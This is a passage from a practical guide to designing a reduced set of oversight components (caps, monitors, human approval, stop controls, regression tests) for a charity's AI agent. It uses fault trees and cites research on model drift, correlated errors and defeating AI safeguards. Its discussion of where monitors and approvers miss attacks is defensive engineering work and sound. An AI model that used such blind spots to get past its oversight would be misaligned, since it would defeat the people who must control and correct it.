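### A fixed set of questions

Sampling takes weeks to reveal a problem, which is too slow when the provider is about to replace the model. The charity needs a regression set, a fixed set of questions with known correct answers that staff rerun after every change to the model or its instructions.

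A set of 50 might include each common type of eviction notice, the main languages, the longest case files, a request for more than £150, and every serious failure the agent has had. Software can check the dates and amounts. If 20 answers need a caseworker's judgement, each rerun takes 80 minutes. Where the provider allows it, staff should run the set before the new version deals with any tenants. They should also rerun it monthly, in case something has changed without notice.

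Even if the agent answers all 50 questions correctly, the rule of three means it could still fail on up to 6% of questions like these. The set also goes out of date. When housing law changes, some of the "correct" answers become wrong, and tenants will ask new questions that the set doesn't include. Staff shouldn't keep adjusting the agent's instructions just to make it pass these questions, since it might improve only on them.

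The computing cost depends mostly on how often the set runs. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that asking a model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Asking them once a week would cost about $2. The charity's questions would cost more because they come with long documents, but the 80 minutes of marking would still be the main expense.

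### When the provider changes the model

A provider may update a model to make it safer, replace it with a cheaper version or alter the servers it runs on, and may not tell customers. The version number in the charity's log won't necessarily change.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes by sending a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 hosted models from ten providers. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of its answer, which costs about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. Of the four providers they describe contacting, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

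The researchers had no independent way to confirm the changes, and they flagged only large shifts, so the true number could be higher or lower. The results also differed by provider. The study found no changes in OpenAI's 19 models over a combined 6.9 years of tracking, but by the rule of three, that is still consistent with up to 0.43 changes per model per year.

Many services don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for prompts on which two first words are almost equally likely, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model usually makes it give the same word every time. The researchers checked 53 hosted models once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider's public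 records confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected customers to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year per model.

The method found usable prompts for only about three-quarters of the services in a wider test, and it failed for two models because the service hid their reasoning. It also needs direct access to the model. The charity buys a finished agent, so it would have to ask its provider to run the checks or rely on its own regression set. That set is less sensitive to small changes, but it tests the answers that tenants depend on. A one-word check can detect a change without showing whether the agent's advice is now worse. *You've Changed* (2025) argues that this is still useful, because developers then know where to start looking when an application misbehaves.

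The provider itself may not know anything is wrong. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model, yet they went undetected for weeks.

When the charity learns of a change, staff should rerun the regression set the same day and reset Pryce's score to 1. They should also restart any long sample. If the model changed in week six of a ten-week sample, the data from the first five weeks come from an agent the charity no longer uses.

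## How to test which components a guarantee depends on

Once the charity knows roughly how often each component misses a failure, it can estimate what would happen without that component. The estimate depends on whether the components need each other or back each other up. If nobody can stop the agent, detecting a fault achieves nothing. But if the monitor misses a wrong payment, a caseworker who approves payments may still catch it.

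Reliability engineers map these relationships with fault trees. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) described the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) adapted it for NASA. A fault tree starts with the outcome to avoid, called the top event, and works back to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins failures that must all happen.

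A minimal cut set is a group of failures that together are enough to cause the top event, but aren't enough if any one of them is missing. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that a minimal cut set with only one member is a single point of failure.

### Chains and backups

Suppose an update makes the agent send tenants the wrong form. To halt it in time, the charity has to detect the fault, deliver an alert, decide to halt the agent and stop it. The invented success rates for these steps are 0.90, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.90, each measured only when the earlier steps have worked. The whole chain succeeds 54% of the time:

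*0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.54*

If the charity removed any link, that link's rate would be zero, and so would the product. In the fault tree, an OR gate joins the four failures, and each failure is a minimal cut set by itself, so all four links are essential, including the weakest.

Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a shortcut that adds up the probabilities of the cut sets, but they warn that it works only when those probabilities are small. Here the probabilities are too large, because people miss things far more often than spacecraft valves stick. The shortcut would give a 55% chance of failure, when the true figure is 46%, so a deployer should multiply the success rates instead.

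Other components back each other up. If a cap, a monitor and a caseworker all check a payment, a wrong payment gets through only if all three miss it. An AND gate joins their three failures, which together form one minimal cut set. The charity can swap one of these components for another, or make up for a weak one with a strong one, but a better monitor can't make up for a missing stop control.

### The charity's wrong payments

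Moira Bell's guarantee covers the size of payments and the accounts they go to. The payment system enforces both rules exactly, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a monitor or an approver. But a £60 payment to the wrong tenant could satisfy both rules. Suppose the trustees want a wider guarantee, that no more than 5% of the wrong payments the agent attempts will leave the charity's account. They are considering three components:

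- The cap, which here includes the list of confirmed accounts, misses 10% of wrong payments. These are small payments to another tenant's confirmed account.
- A blocking monitor misses 23.5%, the rate for the charity's filter cascade.
- A caseworker who approves each payment misses 86.4%. This figure comes from Anthropic's test of people approving coding commands, because the charity has no figure of its own.

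The first two rates are invented. If the three components miss payments independently, the share that gets past all of them is

*0.10 × 0.235 × 0.864 = 0.020, or 2.0%*

| Component removed | Wrong payments that get through | Within the 5% limit? | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | Yes | |
| Human approval | 2.4% | Yes | 1.2 |
| Blocking monitor | 8.6% | No | 4.3 |
| Cap | 20% | No | 10 |

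At these rates, the cap and the monitor are essential to this guarantee. Human approval is optional whatever the caseworker's miss rate, because the 2.4% that gets through without approval depends only on the other two rates. But the borrowed figure for the caseworker's miss rate does affect whether the cap and the monitor are essential. If the caseworker caught nine wrong payments in ten, only 1% would get through without the monitor and 2.4% without the cap. The charity could then drop any one of the three components, but not two.

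The last column shows risk achievement worth, which *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2012) defines as the risk when a component has failed divided by the ordinary risk. Without the cap, ten times as many wrong payments get through.

Birnbaum importance is the risk when a component has failed minus the risk when it works perfectly. In the payment case, any perfect component would stop everything, so this measure equals the share that gets through without the component. The measure is more useful for a chain. The Birnbaum importance of the decision step is 0.77 (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90) and that of the alert delivery step is 0.57, so improving decisions helps more than improving delivery by the same amount. Raising the decision rate from 0.70 to 0.85, perhaps with a clearer rule about when to halt the agent, would raise the chain's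 success rate from 54% to 65%. Adding a second monitor that raised detection from 0.90 to 0.99 would raise it only to 59%.

In report NUREG/CR-3385 for the nuclear regulator, Vesely, Davis and colleagues recommend using risk achievement worth to find the features that keep risk at its present level. For choosing improvements, they recommend risk reduction worth, which shows how far the risk would fall if a component never failed. A deployer deciding what to cut needs risk achievement worth, but should still compare the result with the guarantee's limit. If the trustees had set the limit at 2.2%, human approval would have been essential despite its low score.

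The calculation assumes that every payment the monitor flags is stopped, but a caseworker has to read each flag and decide. If the caseworker wrongly released 30% of the wrong payments that the monitor held, the two together would stop 54% of wrong payments instead of 76.5%. Without separate approval, 4.6% of wrong payments would then get through, barely within the limit.

### When components fail together

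Multiplying the miss rates assumes that one component's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that if the components depend on each other, the chance that they fail together may be much greater than the product. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

Suppose the monitor and the caseworker both read the agent's summary of a tenant's request. In 10% of cases the summary names the wrong tenant, and both approve the payment because it matches the summary. In the other 90%, they miss wrong payments independently at the rates above. The share that gets through is

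*0.10 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.235 × 0.864) = 0.028, or 2.8%*

This is about 40% more than before. Giving the caseworker the tenant's original email would remove the shared cause without requiring extra resources. The monitor should read the email too, since a summary can mislead it even when no person is involved.

Two components can also fail together because they use the same model or receive the same faulty input, such as an out-of-date list of tenants. Switching one component to a different company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. After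 the researchers adjusted for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds the same pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Under the design effect from the sampling calculations, three models with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable, so better models may not solve the problem. These tests used exam questions and forecasts, and nobody knows how closely two models'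 errors would match on the charity's payments.

Monitors of different kinds seem to overlap less than monitors of the same kind. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempts to defeat Anthropic's safeguards, a probe and an external classifier agreed less closely than two external classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two classifiers helped modestly. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit from pairing probes with language models. The charity can't run a probe, but it can combine an exact rule, a model and a person who sees the original documents.

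People and models can also miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test, people blocked 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. People blocked 13.6% overall, so a deployer that expected human approval to catch that share of what got past the classifier would have expected more than twice as many catches as it got.

### Switching components off

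The charity can test these estimates by planting wrong payments or replaying past cases. It should do this in a test copy of its systems, because switching off the cap on live payments would expose the charity to the losses it wants to prevent.

The easiest method is to run every case through every component, including cases that an earlier component would have stopped, and record each verdict in a spreadsheet. Staff can then count how many wrong payments would get through without each component, and without each pair of components. The number of pairs rises from three with three components to 21 with seven.

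The number of cases needed depends on how much the component contributes. The sample-size formula for random reviews also works here, with *p* as the share of wrong payments that only this component stops.

| Component | Wrong payments that only it stops | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 18% | 15 |
| Blocking monitor | 6.6% | 44 |
| Human approval | 0.32% | 936 |

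Testing approval on 936 cases would take a caseworker more than 62 hours. The charity can't spare that time, and it doesn't need the exact figure to see that the guarantee holds without approval. Software can run the cap and the monitor on hundreds of cases without using staff time.

To check the whole guarantee, the charity would need to test 59 wrong payments and have none get through, which would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% do. But a package that lets 2.4% through would pass this test only about a quarter of the time. With 300 cases, the charity could let up to eight through and still reach the same confidence, and the package would pass about 72% of the time.

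Removing components one at a time can mislead when two of them are substitutes. Suppose the charity has two defences against paying the same request twice. The payment system refuses a repeated reference number, and a fixed rule holds a second payment of the same amount to the same tenant on the same day. Staff try 100 duplicate payments, all small enough to stay under the cap, with these invented results.

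| What is switched on | Duplicates that get through |
|---|---|
| Both checks | 1 |
| The fixed rule only | 3 |
| The reference check only | 4 |
| Neither | 100 |

With a limit of 5%, each check appears optional. If staff looked only at the results of removing one check at a time and then dropped both, every duplicate would get through. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), similarly warned the US nuclear regulator that components may matter little individually but a great deal as a group. The charity should drop one check, probably the more expensive, and repeat the tests on what remains. They will show that the remaining check is essential.

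Staff also have to decide what "switched off" means. If the monitor is off, the payments it would have checked might go straight through, or they might all wait for a caseworker. If they all wait, caseworkers could stop every wrong payment, and the monitor would seem to contribute nothing in the test.

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. The researchers studied BARBICAN, a security gateway from their own group that screens an AI agent's requests to outside tools. Early stages deal with the obvious cases and pass borderline ones to a classifier. Of the 25,000 prompts the researchers ran through the gateway, 7,453 reached the classifier. Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what happened to the cases it would have judged. Most of the detections credited to the classifier came from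 a rule that blocked anything still unresolved.

They then left the classifier connected but replaced its verdict with a constant. This showed that its verdicts could change at most 152 decisions, all of them on attacks. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one made almost no difference. This is only one system, but the usual test seems widespread. In 16 of the 19 layered defences they sampled, contributions were measured by removing or isolating components. None was tested with a constant verdict, and only one came with a full explanation of where the removed stage's cases went.

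The charity can copy this test. It first makes the monitor return "acceptable" for every payment, which shows what would get through without the monitor's judgement. It then makes the monitor return "wrong" for every payment. If the same payments go through both times, the monitor's verdicts aren't reaching the payment system. Without this test, the charity could pay for a badly connected monitor for months before anyone noticed.

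### Risk reduced per euro and per hour

An optional component may still be worth the time it takes. To rank the three components, suppose the agent makes 1,300 payments a year, or 25 a week, and 10 of the 1,300 are wrong. Approving each payment takes four minutes. The monitor wrongly holds 5% of correct payments, and a caseworker needs four minutes to release each one. Testing the cap takes three hours a year. All these figures are invented.

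| Component | Wrong payments a year that only it stops | Euros a year | Staff hours a year | Hours per wrong payment stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 1.83 | 0 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Blocking monitor | 0.66 | 9 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Human approval | 0.03 | 0 | 87 | 2,700 |

Human approval looks like good value in euros because it costs nothing, but it comes last by a wide margin when the components are ranked by staff hours. The charity should use the ranking by staff hours because it is much shorter of hours than of euros. The 87 hours of approval would stop one extra wrong payment about every 31 years, and the cap limits any such payment to £150.

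The order of the components can reverse for another guarantee. The cap does nothing about wrong eviction dates, and the only check on them is Tom Adeyemi, who spends 69 hours a year reading the eviction emails. If he finds nine of the ten wrong dates in a year, each one takes 7.7 hours. Even if a caseworker also caught 90% of wrong payments, approval would take about 410 hours for each extra one stopped, because the cap and the monitor would already have dealt with most of them.

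Tests of AI defences also show that a component's value depends on the type of failure. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tests safeguards for groups of AI agents that work together. Exact checks on routing, message format and permissions reduced the share of successful attacks only from 27.1% to 26.4%. Guards on the individual agents reduced it to 7.8%, and checks on the content of the agents' messages reduced it further, to 5.1%. On one set of attacks, the individual guards alone cut the success rate from 34.5% to zero, so the other checks could not lower it further. Exact rules were the least useful components in those tests, but the charity's cap, which is also an exact rule, is the most useful component for payments.

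*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compares defences by category of threat. It sets up a server with no defences, two servers that each add one family of defences, and a fourth that combines both families with two extra controls. Only the fourth is designed to close every category. A deployer that needs protection against just one category might do as well with a single family. The extra controls make it hard to tell how much the two families achieve together, so a deployer running its own version of the test should combine the two families without adding anything else.

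Before dropping a component that ranks low for one guarantee, the charity has to check whether the other guarantees depend on it. The logs, for example, don't stop any wrong payments, but the charity can't list what the agent did without them. By contrast, it could stop approving payments by hand without affecting any other guarantee.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Critics can fairly object that these probabilities are guesses and that multiplying them gives a false impression of precision. The charity invented two of its three miss rates and took the third from software testing. Borgonovo and Smith cite earlier findings that uncertainty about the inputs can noticeably change how components rank.

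Without an explicit estimate, people usually rely on an unstated guess. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of landing astronauts on the moon and returning them safely. The result discouraged NASA from calculating such risks, and the agency relied on qualitative methods until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986. Apollo's success suggests that the estimate was too pessimistic, but NASA went without a tool that it later decided it needed.

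Rough figures are often enough. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic failures accounted for more than 90% of the risk, and the important ones stood out by factors of ten or more. The charity's three components are closer in importance than that, so it should try a range of values.

| Assumption | Cap misses | Monitor misses | Approver misses | All three in place | Without approval |
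|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 10% | 23.5% | 86.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Everything works better | 5% | 15% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Everything works worse | 20% | 45% | 95% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Cap and monitor worse, approver better | 20% | 45% | 20% | 1.8% | 9.0% |

The guarantee holds with or without approval in the first two rows and fails either way in the third. Approval is essential only in the last row, where the cap and the monitor are weak and the caseworker is good. The trustees therefore first need better figures for the cap and the monitor, which take few resources to obtain.

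Filling gaps with pessimistic figures can be a mistake. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest starting with a high rate of human error and measuring it more accurately if the result depends on it. That is cautious for estimating how large the total risk might be. But when the charity is deciding which component to drop, a high miss rate makes the person look dispensable, so the charity should also try a low one.

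The largest uncertainty is whether the components fail together. In the worst case, everything that gets past the cap also gets past the monitor and the caseworker, and 10% of wrong payments go through. This is plausible because a modest payment to a real tenant's confirmed account looks ordinary at every check. The charity can test for this by running the monitor only on wrong payments that the cap would allow. To bring the 10% down to 5%, the monitor has to catch at least half of them. If it catches at least 20 out of 30 seeded cases of this kind, the charity can be 95% confident that the monitor catches more than half. The test would cost less than €2 and would not assume that the components fail independently, though it would still rely on the estimate that the cap misses 10% of wrong payments.

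Trying a range of values can't correct for a failure that is missing from the tree. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warns that gaps in a risk model, including incomplete treatment of human performance, distort its measures of importance. The charity's tree leaves out the possibility that a caseworker confirms the wrong account number for a tenant. If that happens, the payment system will accept the number, the monitor will find it on the confirmed list and the approver will see nothing unusual. That mistake is a minimal cut set by itself, and better monitoring wouldn't help. A second caseworker could phone each tenant to check the number before the first payment, so that two people would have to make a mistake before money went to the wrong account.

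## How to write, try out and revise the reduced package

The charity now knows which components each guarantee depends on, but that knowledge is spread across test results, software settings and the memories of four people. If the payment monitor stops working while Moira Bell is on leave, somebody else has to decide within minutes whether the agent may keep paying tenants. That person needs a written specification short enough to read in the time available.

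### What goes on the page

All the guarantees can fit on one page if each takes a few lines. The right-hand column shows the charity's entry, with invented figures, for the wider payment guarantee its trustees were considering.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the agent may do, for whom and with which tools | Emergency payments to tenants with an open case |
| Guarantee | The promise, with its limit and time | No more than 5% of the wrong payments the agent attempts leave the account |
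| Components | Everything the guarantee fails without | Payment caps, confirmed accounts, payment monitor |
| Owner | One person and a deputy | Moira Bell; S. Khan |
| Threshold | The result that obliges the owner to act | The monitor holds fewer than 20 of 30 test payments |
| Test date | The last test and the next | 5 October 2026; 5 January 2027 |
| Accepted risk | The harm that remains, in numbers | One wrong payment of up to £150 about every four years |
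| If a component fails | How long the agent may continue, and on what conditions | Monitor: three working days, while a caseworker approves each payment |

Aviation's minimum equipment lists are a good model for the last line of this page, but an existing set of basic cybersecurity measures is a better model for choosing the components.

### Minimum equipment lists

An aircraft can fly safely with some of its equipment out of order. One that won't fly at night, for example, may not need a landing light. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains how airlines write lists of such items. For each item, the list gives the number that must work, the time allowed for repair and any restrictions until then. Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work.

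The standard repair times are 3, 10 and 120 days, not counting the day someone records the fault. *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014), from the European regulator EASA, allows flights other than commercial air transport to operate with a faulty autopilot for up to ten days, provided that the crew can't engage it and the flight doesn't require one.

The FAA rejects vague conditions such as "may be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use". For a device that measures distance, it would accept a condition that the flight stays below 24,000 feet. It also expects anyone who proposes a new entry to explain:

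- what happens if the aircraft flies without the item
- what takes over the item's function
- which further failure would then matter most
- how much extra work the crew will have.

The charity can answer the same questions for each of its components, and should keep a printed copy of the answers beside the instructions for halting the agent. The FAA requires crews to have direct access to their list before take-off, and doesn't let them rely on hearing it read by phone or radio.

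An equipment list lets an aircraft that normally has everything fly temporarily without some items, and the FAA doesn't intend it for indefinite use. The charity's package leaves some components out permanently, so the charity can't use an equipment list to choose which ones to omit.

Airlines also start from a master list that specialists prepare for each type of aircraft. They may make their own version stricter but not looser, and the regulator has to approve it. Nobody publishes such a list for housing-advice agents, and nobody outside the charity approves its version.

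Finally, a failing monitor is usually harder to notice than a broken landing light, because it can run normally while missing far more than it used to. If the three days allowed for repair start only when someone notices the problem, the monitor might be useless for weeks before then. The charity can shorten that period by sending the monitor a known wrong payment every working morning and checking that it holds the payment.

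### The first group of the CIS Controls

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes 153 safeguards against cyberattacks. Its Implementation Group 1 contains 56 of them and suits small and medium-sized organisations with little security expertise. CIS calls this group "essential cyber hygiene" and recommends it to every organisation.

CIS and its volunteers first sorted the safeguards by cost and difficulty. CIS then compared them with data on the five most common types of attack. The first group, just over a third of the safeguards, defended against 77% of the techniques that attackers used, and the full set defended against 91%. These are percentages of techniques, so a small organisation using the first group would not necessarily stop 77% of attacks.

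CIS's *Essential Cyber Hygiene* estimates that commercial tools for the first group should cost less than 20% of an organisation's IT budget, whatever its size. A single inventory tool can serve seven safeguards, so an organisation doesn't need a separate tool for each of the 56. Staff at the charity likewise use the same logs to investigate faults, trace wrong record entries and draw a random sample.

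A small deployer can copy the method by starting with measures that are cheap and easy to run, and then checking them against the ways things go wrong. The second step is harder for AI. CIS could use industry data because the same attacks hit many organisations, but the charity has to rely mostly on its own reviews to learn how its agent fails.

The first group is also meant for organisations that hold low-sensitivity data, mainly about staff and finances, and face attackers who haven't singled them out, but the charity holds files on tenants' debts and illnesses. CIS also acknowledges that the behaviour of AI systems can shift with every model update, whereas a secure setting usually stays secure until somebody changes it.

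CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) therefore reinterprets the safeguards for agents. Its summary, *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, lists strict limits on tools, full records of actions and mandatory human involvement in high-impact actions. The charity's package includes the first two but involves people more selectively, because having them approve every payment would hardly improve the result.

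### The charity's full package

Suppose the trustees adopt the wider payment guarantee alongside the original four. The table gives the full package, with invented figures. The minutes shown exclude time for Alan Marsh's drills, which he runs in his own hours as director, and for confirming tenants' bank accounts, which is part of ordinary casework.

| Component | Status | Guarantee lost without it, or reason it is optional | Euros a week | Minutes a week |
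|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment caps and confirmed accounts | Essential | Payment limits, and wrong payments | 0 | 3 |
| Payment monitor, with a test every working morning | Essential | Wrong payments: 10% would get through | 0.44 | 9 |
| Caseworker who reads every email with an eviction date | Essential | Eviction dates | 0 | 80 |
| Random sample of 29 tasks | Essential | Case records: staff wouldn't notice errors | 0 | 116 |
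| Saved versions of case records | Essential | Case records: staff couldn't restore entries | 0 | 0 |
| Complete logs, separate accounts and network restriction | Essential | Halt and history | 0.01 | 0 |
| Stop control, and a contact address for reports | Essential | Halt and history | 0 | 4 |
| Planted eviction dates and monthly question set | Required as tests | Staff wouldn't know whether the guarantees held | 0 | 26 |
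| **Total for the reduced package** | | | **0.45** | **238** |
| Sending cap | Optional, kept | It costs nothing and limits harms that nobody listed | 0 | 0 |
| One-hour hold on payments | Optional, dropped | The monitor already checks payments before release | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor for all other tasks | Optional, dropped | No guarantee covers the failures it finds | 4.59 | 36 |
| Caseworker approval of every payment | Optional, dropped | Only 2.4% of wrong payments get through without it | 0 | 100 |

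The network restriction is essential because the charity's logs come from its own payment, email and case systems. If the agent could use other websites, staff couldn't list everything it had done.

The monitor for all other tasks is the hardest component to give up. It would find about two failures a week and take 17 staff minutes for each, far less than the hours Tom Adeyemi spends for each wrong eviction date he finds. But most of those failures would be clumsy or incomplete replies, which the charity has made no promises about. Keeping the monitor would put the total 34 minutes over the four-hour limit. The trustees decide to launch without it, record the risk and make the monitor the first addition if more time becomes available.

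The package leaves two minutes a week to spare. If the provider changes the model, an extra run of the question set takes 80 minutes, so staff should agree in advance which appointments they will postpone.

### When a component fails

The charity's rules for degraded operation follow the format of an equipment list.

| What is out of order | How long the agent may continue | Conditions until staff fix it |
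|---|---|---|
| Payment caps or confirmed accounts | No payments | Caseworkers pay tenants by hand |
| Payment monitor | 3 working days | A caseworker approves each payment |
| Eviction reviews, because no trained reader is available | No eviction emails | The email system holds them and sends tenants a phone number |
| Weekly random sample | 3 days after it was due | The agent then loses permission to edit records |
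| Saved versions of records | No edits | The agent may only read records |
| Logs, or the ability to suspend accounts | Not at all | Staff halt the agent through the provider |
| Sending cap | 10 days | Staff check the number of sent emails every morning |

The time limit on the payment monitor works because few wrong payments happen in three days. The agent makes about 15 payments in that time, 10 in 1,300 are wrong, and the caps let through 10% of those:

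*15 × 10/1,300 × 0.10 = 0.012*

Even if the caseworker caught nothing, the charity would send a wrong payment in about one in 87 such outages. It can't meet its 5% limit during the outage, but the trustees may accept such a small risk. If the outage lasted 120 days, the chance of a wrong payment would be more than one in four.

The FAA lets airlines extend the 3-day and 10-day limits once, for no longer than the original period, if they notify the agency within 24 hours. Moira Bell could have the same power, provided she tells the trustees.

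Several components may fail together. EASA's *ED Decision 2020/012/R* (2020) warns airlines that even a master list is unlikely to cover every combination of failures. The charity's staff can't analyse combinations during an emergency, so they need a simpler rule, which is to halt the agent if two essential components are out of order.

Staff should also look for the cause of a fault before they use the table. In 2008 a Spanair MD-82 returned to its stand in Madrid because a temperature probe was heating on the ground, which it should do only in flight. According to AeroSafety World (2011), a technician found in the equipment list that the aircraft could fly without probe heating if no icing was forecast. He proposed disconnecting the heater, and the captain agreed. The aircraft crashed on take-off, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

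GCS Safety's *Safety Sense* (2020) reports that the list did not require a check of the take-off warning system, which alerts pilots to a wrong flap setting, before a flight without the heater. The investigators recommended adding that check, and asked the European regulator to clarify that staff need to identify the source of a fault before using a list. *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008* reports that they also found staff had applied the list incorrectly, but could not link this to the crash.

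The charity could make a similar mistake if its payment monitor stopped after a software update. Staff might follow the three-day rule without realising that the same update had reset the caps. Before they allow any payments, they should test the caps by attempting a payment of £151.

### An assistant that works offline

A hypothetical group that advises seasonal farm workers about pay, housing and injuries would need quite a different package. Its assistant can only answer questions, and it runs on the workers' own phones because many farms have no phone signal. A small guard model checks each answer before the worker sees it, and the phone sends its logs when it next connects, up to 14 days later. Nobody is available to review answers as they appear.

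CIS distinguishes agents that run on a provider's servers, on an organisation's own systems and on local devices, because where an agent runs determines who controls the logs and tools. The group can change anything in its app, but it can't reach a phone that has no signal.

A worker may have four days to contest an eviction, and the group might not see the assistant's answer for 14. It therefore can't promise to find and correct individual mistakes in time. Its guarantees are:

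- The assistant never gives a deadline, a sum of money or a medicine dose except in text that staff have approved.
- The guard model blocks at least 80% of harmful or seriously wrong answers of the kinds in the group's test set.
- If 5% or more of a month's answers are wrong, staff have at least a 95% chance of noticing within 45 days.
- Within 14 days of a decision to withdraw a version, no phone gives advice from it.

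An exact rule can enforce the first promise by blocking any answer that contains a number or date not in the approved text, including numbers written as words. This will also block some harmless answers. To keep the last promise, the app stops generating answers when a phone hasn't connected for 14 days and shows only approved pages until it reconnects.

| Component | Charity's agent | Phone assistant | Why the status changes |
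|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard model | Optional | Essential | Nothing else checks the meaning of an answer before the worker reads it |
| Human review of every high-stakes answer | Essential | Impossible | The worker may act before anyone sees the log |
| Payment caps and payment monitor | Essential | Unnecessary | The assistant can't make payments |
| Control that suspends accounts | Essential | Replaced by the 14-day expiry | A command can't reach a phone without a signal |
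| Complete logs | Essential | Optional | The group promises to notice patterns, not to explain each case |
| Random sample | Essential, weekly | Essential, monthly | The status stays the same, but staff can only improve later answers |

The monthly sample needs 59 answers, or just under four hours' work. Phones can send a small random selection of conversations instead of all of them, which also protects workers' privacy. But the selection comes only from phones that reconnect, so it misses workers who deleted the app after a bad answer. The true failure rate may therefore be higher than the rate in the sample.

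The guard model is the weakest part of this package. Because the assistant's own model runs on the phone, the group could add an activation probe, which did better than the smallest language models in the tests by McKenzie and colleagues. The group would need an engineer to add the probe, but it already needs one to maintain the app.

If the guard model fails to load, the app should show only approved pages and a phone number to call from somewhere with a signal.

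### The acceptance test

Before launch, the charity tests every guarantee in a copy of its systems. Somebody other than the owner runs each test.

| Guarantee | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limits | Attempt a payment of £151, one that takes the seven-day total over £2,000 and one to an unconfirmed account | The payment system refuses all three |
| Wrong payments | Send the monitor 30 wrong payments that the caps would allow | It holds at least 20 |
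| Eviction dates | Mix 29 wrong dates into 60 emails | Adeyemi finds all 29 |
| Case records | Mix 10 wrong entries into 30 record changes | Ruth Pryce finds all 10 |
| Halt and history | Report an invented fault, then ask for the history of a trial task | Halt within 15 minutes; history within 2 working days |

Suppose Pryce finds only 8 of the 10 wrong entries. If she also recognises 80% of errors in live work, 29 reviews a week give her a 95% chance of noticing a problem only when at least 13% of record changes are wrong. To keep the guarantee at 10%, she would need 36 reviews, which would take another 28 minutes a week. The trustees don't have the time, so they change the guarantee to 13%. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of her recognition rate, so she should repeat the test within a few months.

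Adeyemi's result may be too good, because he will soon realise that about half the test emails contain an error. After launch, planting two errors a week gives a fairer test.

The charity should also test its rules for degraded operation. When Bell disconnects the payment monitor, payments should wait for a caseworker. If they go straight through, the charity isn't ready to launch, even if the monitor passed its own test.

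In the first live week, the agent handles only 60 tasks, and staff read everything before it takes effect, which uses the full four hours. If all 60 are acceptable, the charity can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such tasks go wrong. It can then increase the volume over several weeks.

### Triggers for changing the package

The charity should set its triggers before launch, while nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad result.

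| Trigger | What the charity does |
|---|---|
| More than 20 emails a week give an eviction date, two weeks in a row | It finds more reading time or limits the number the agent may send |
| Somebody wants to give the agent a new tool or permission | It lists the harms the tool could cause and repeats the acceptance test before switching it on |
| The provider changes the model | Staff run the question set that day and repeat the 30 payment tests |
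| Pryce's running score reaches 20 | It adds the monitor for all other tasks |
| A guarantee fails, or a harm occurs that nobody had listed | The trustees decide within ten working days whether to add a component |
| The charity takes on a public fund | It checks its legal duties before the agent handles any applications |
| Twelve months pass without a review | The agent loses permission to make payments until the trustees renew the package |

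Higher volume affects some components much more than others. If the agent handled 1,400 tasks a week, Adeyemi would have 40 eviction emails to read instead of 20. Pryce would still need only 29 random reviews, because the sample size depends on the failure rate she wants to detect. The total time would rise from 238 to 323 minutes. The large-model judge couldn't take over Adeyemi's reading, since it catches 85% of failures and the guarantee requires 90%.

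The annual review can also remove components. One organisation that Van der Meulen and colleagues studied merged governance committees that it no longer needed. But the charity shouldn't drop a component just because it caught nothing that year. The payment caps might block no payments in 12 months and still be essential.

### When no affordable package is good enough

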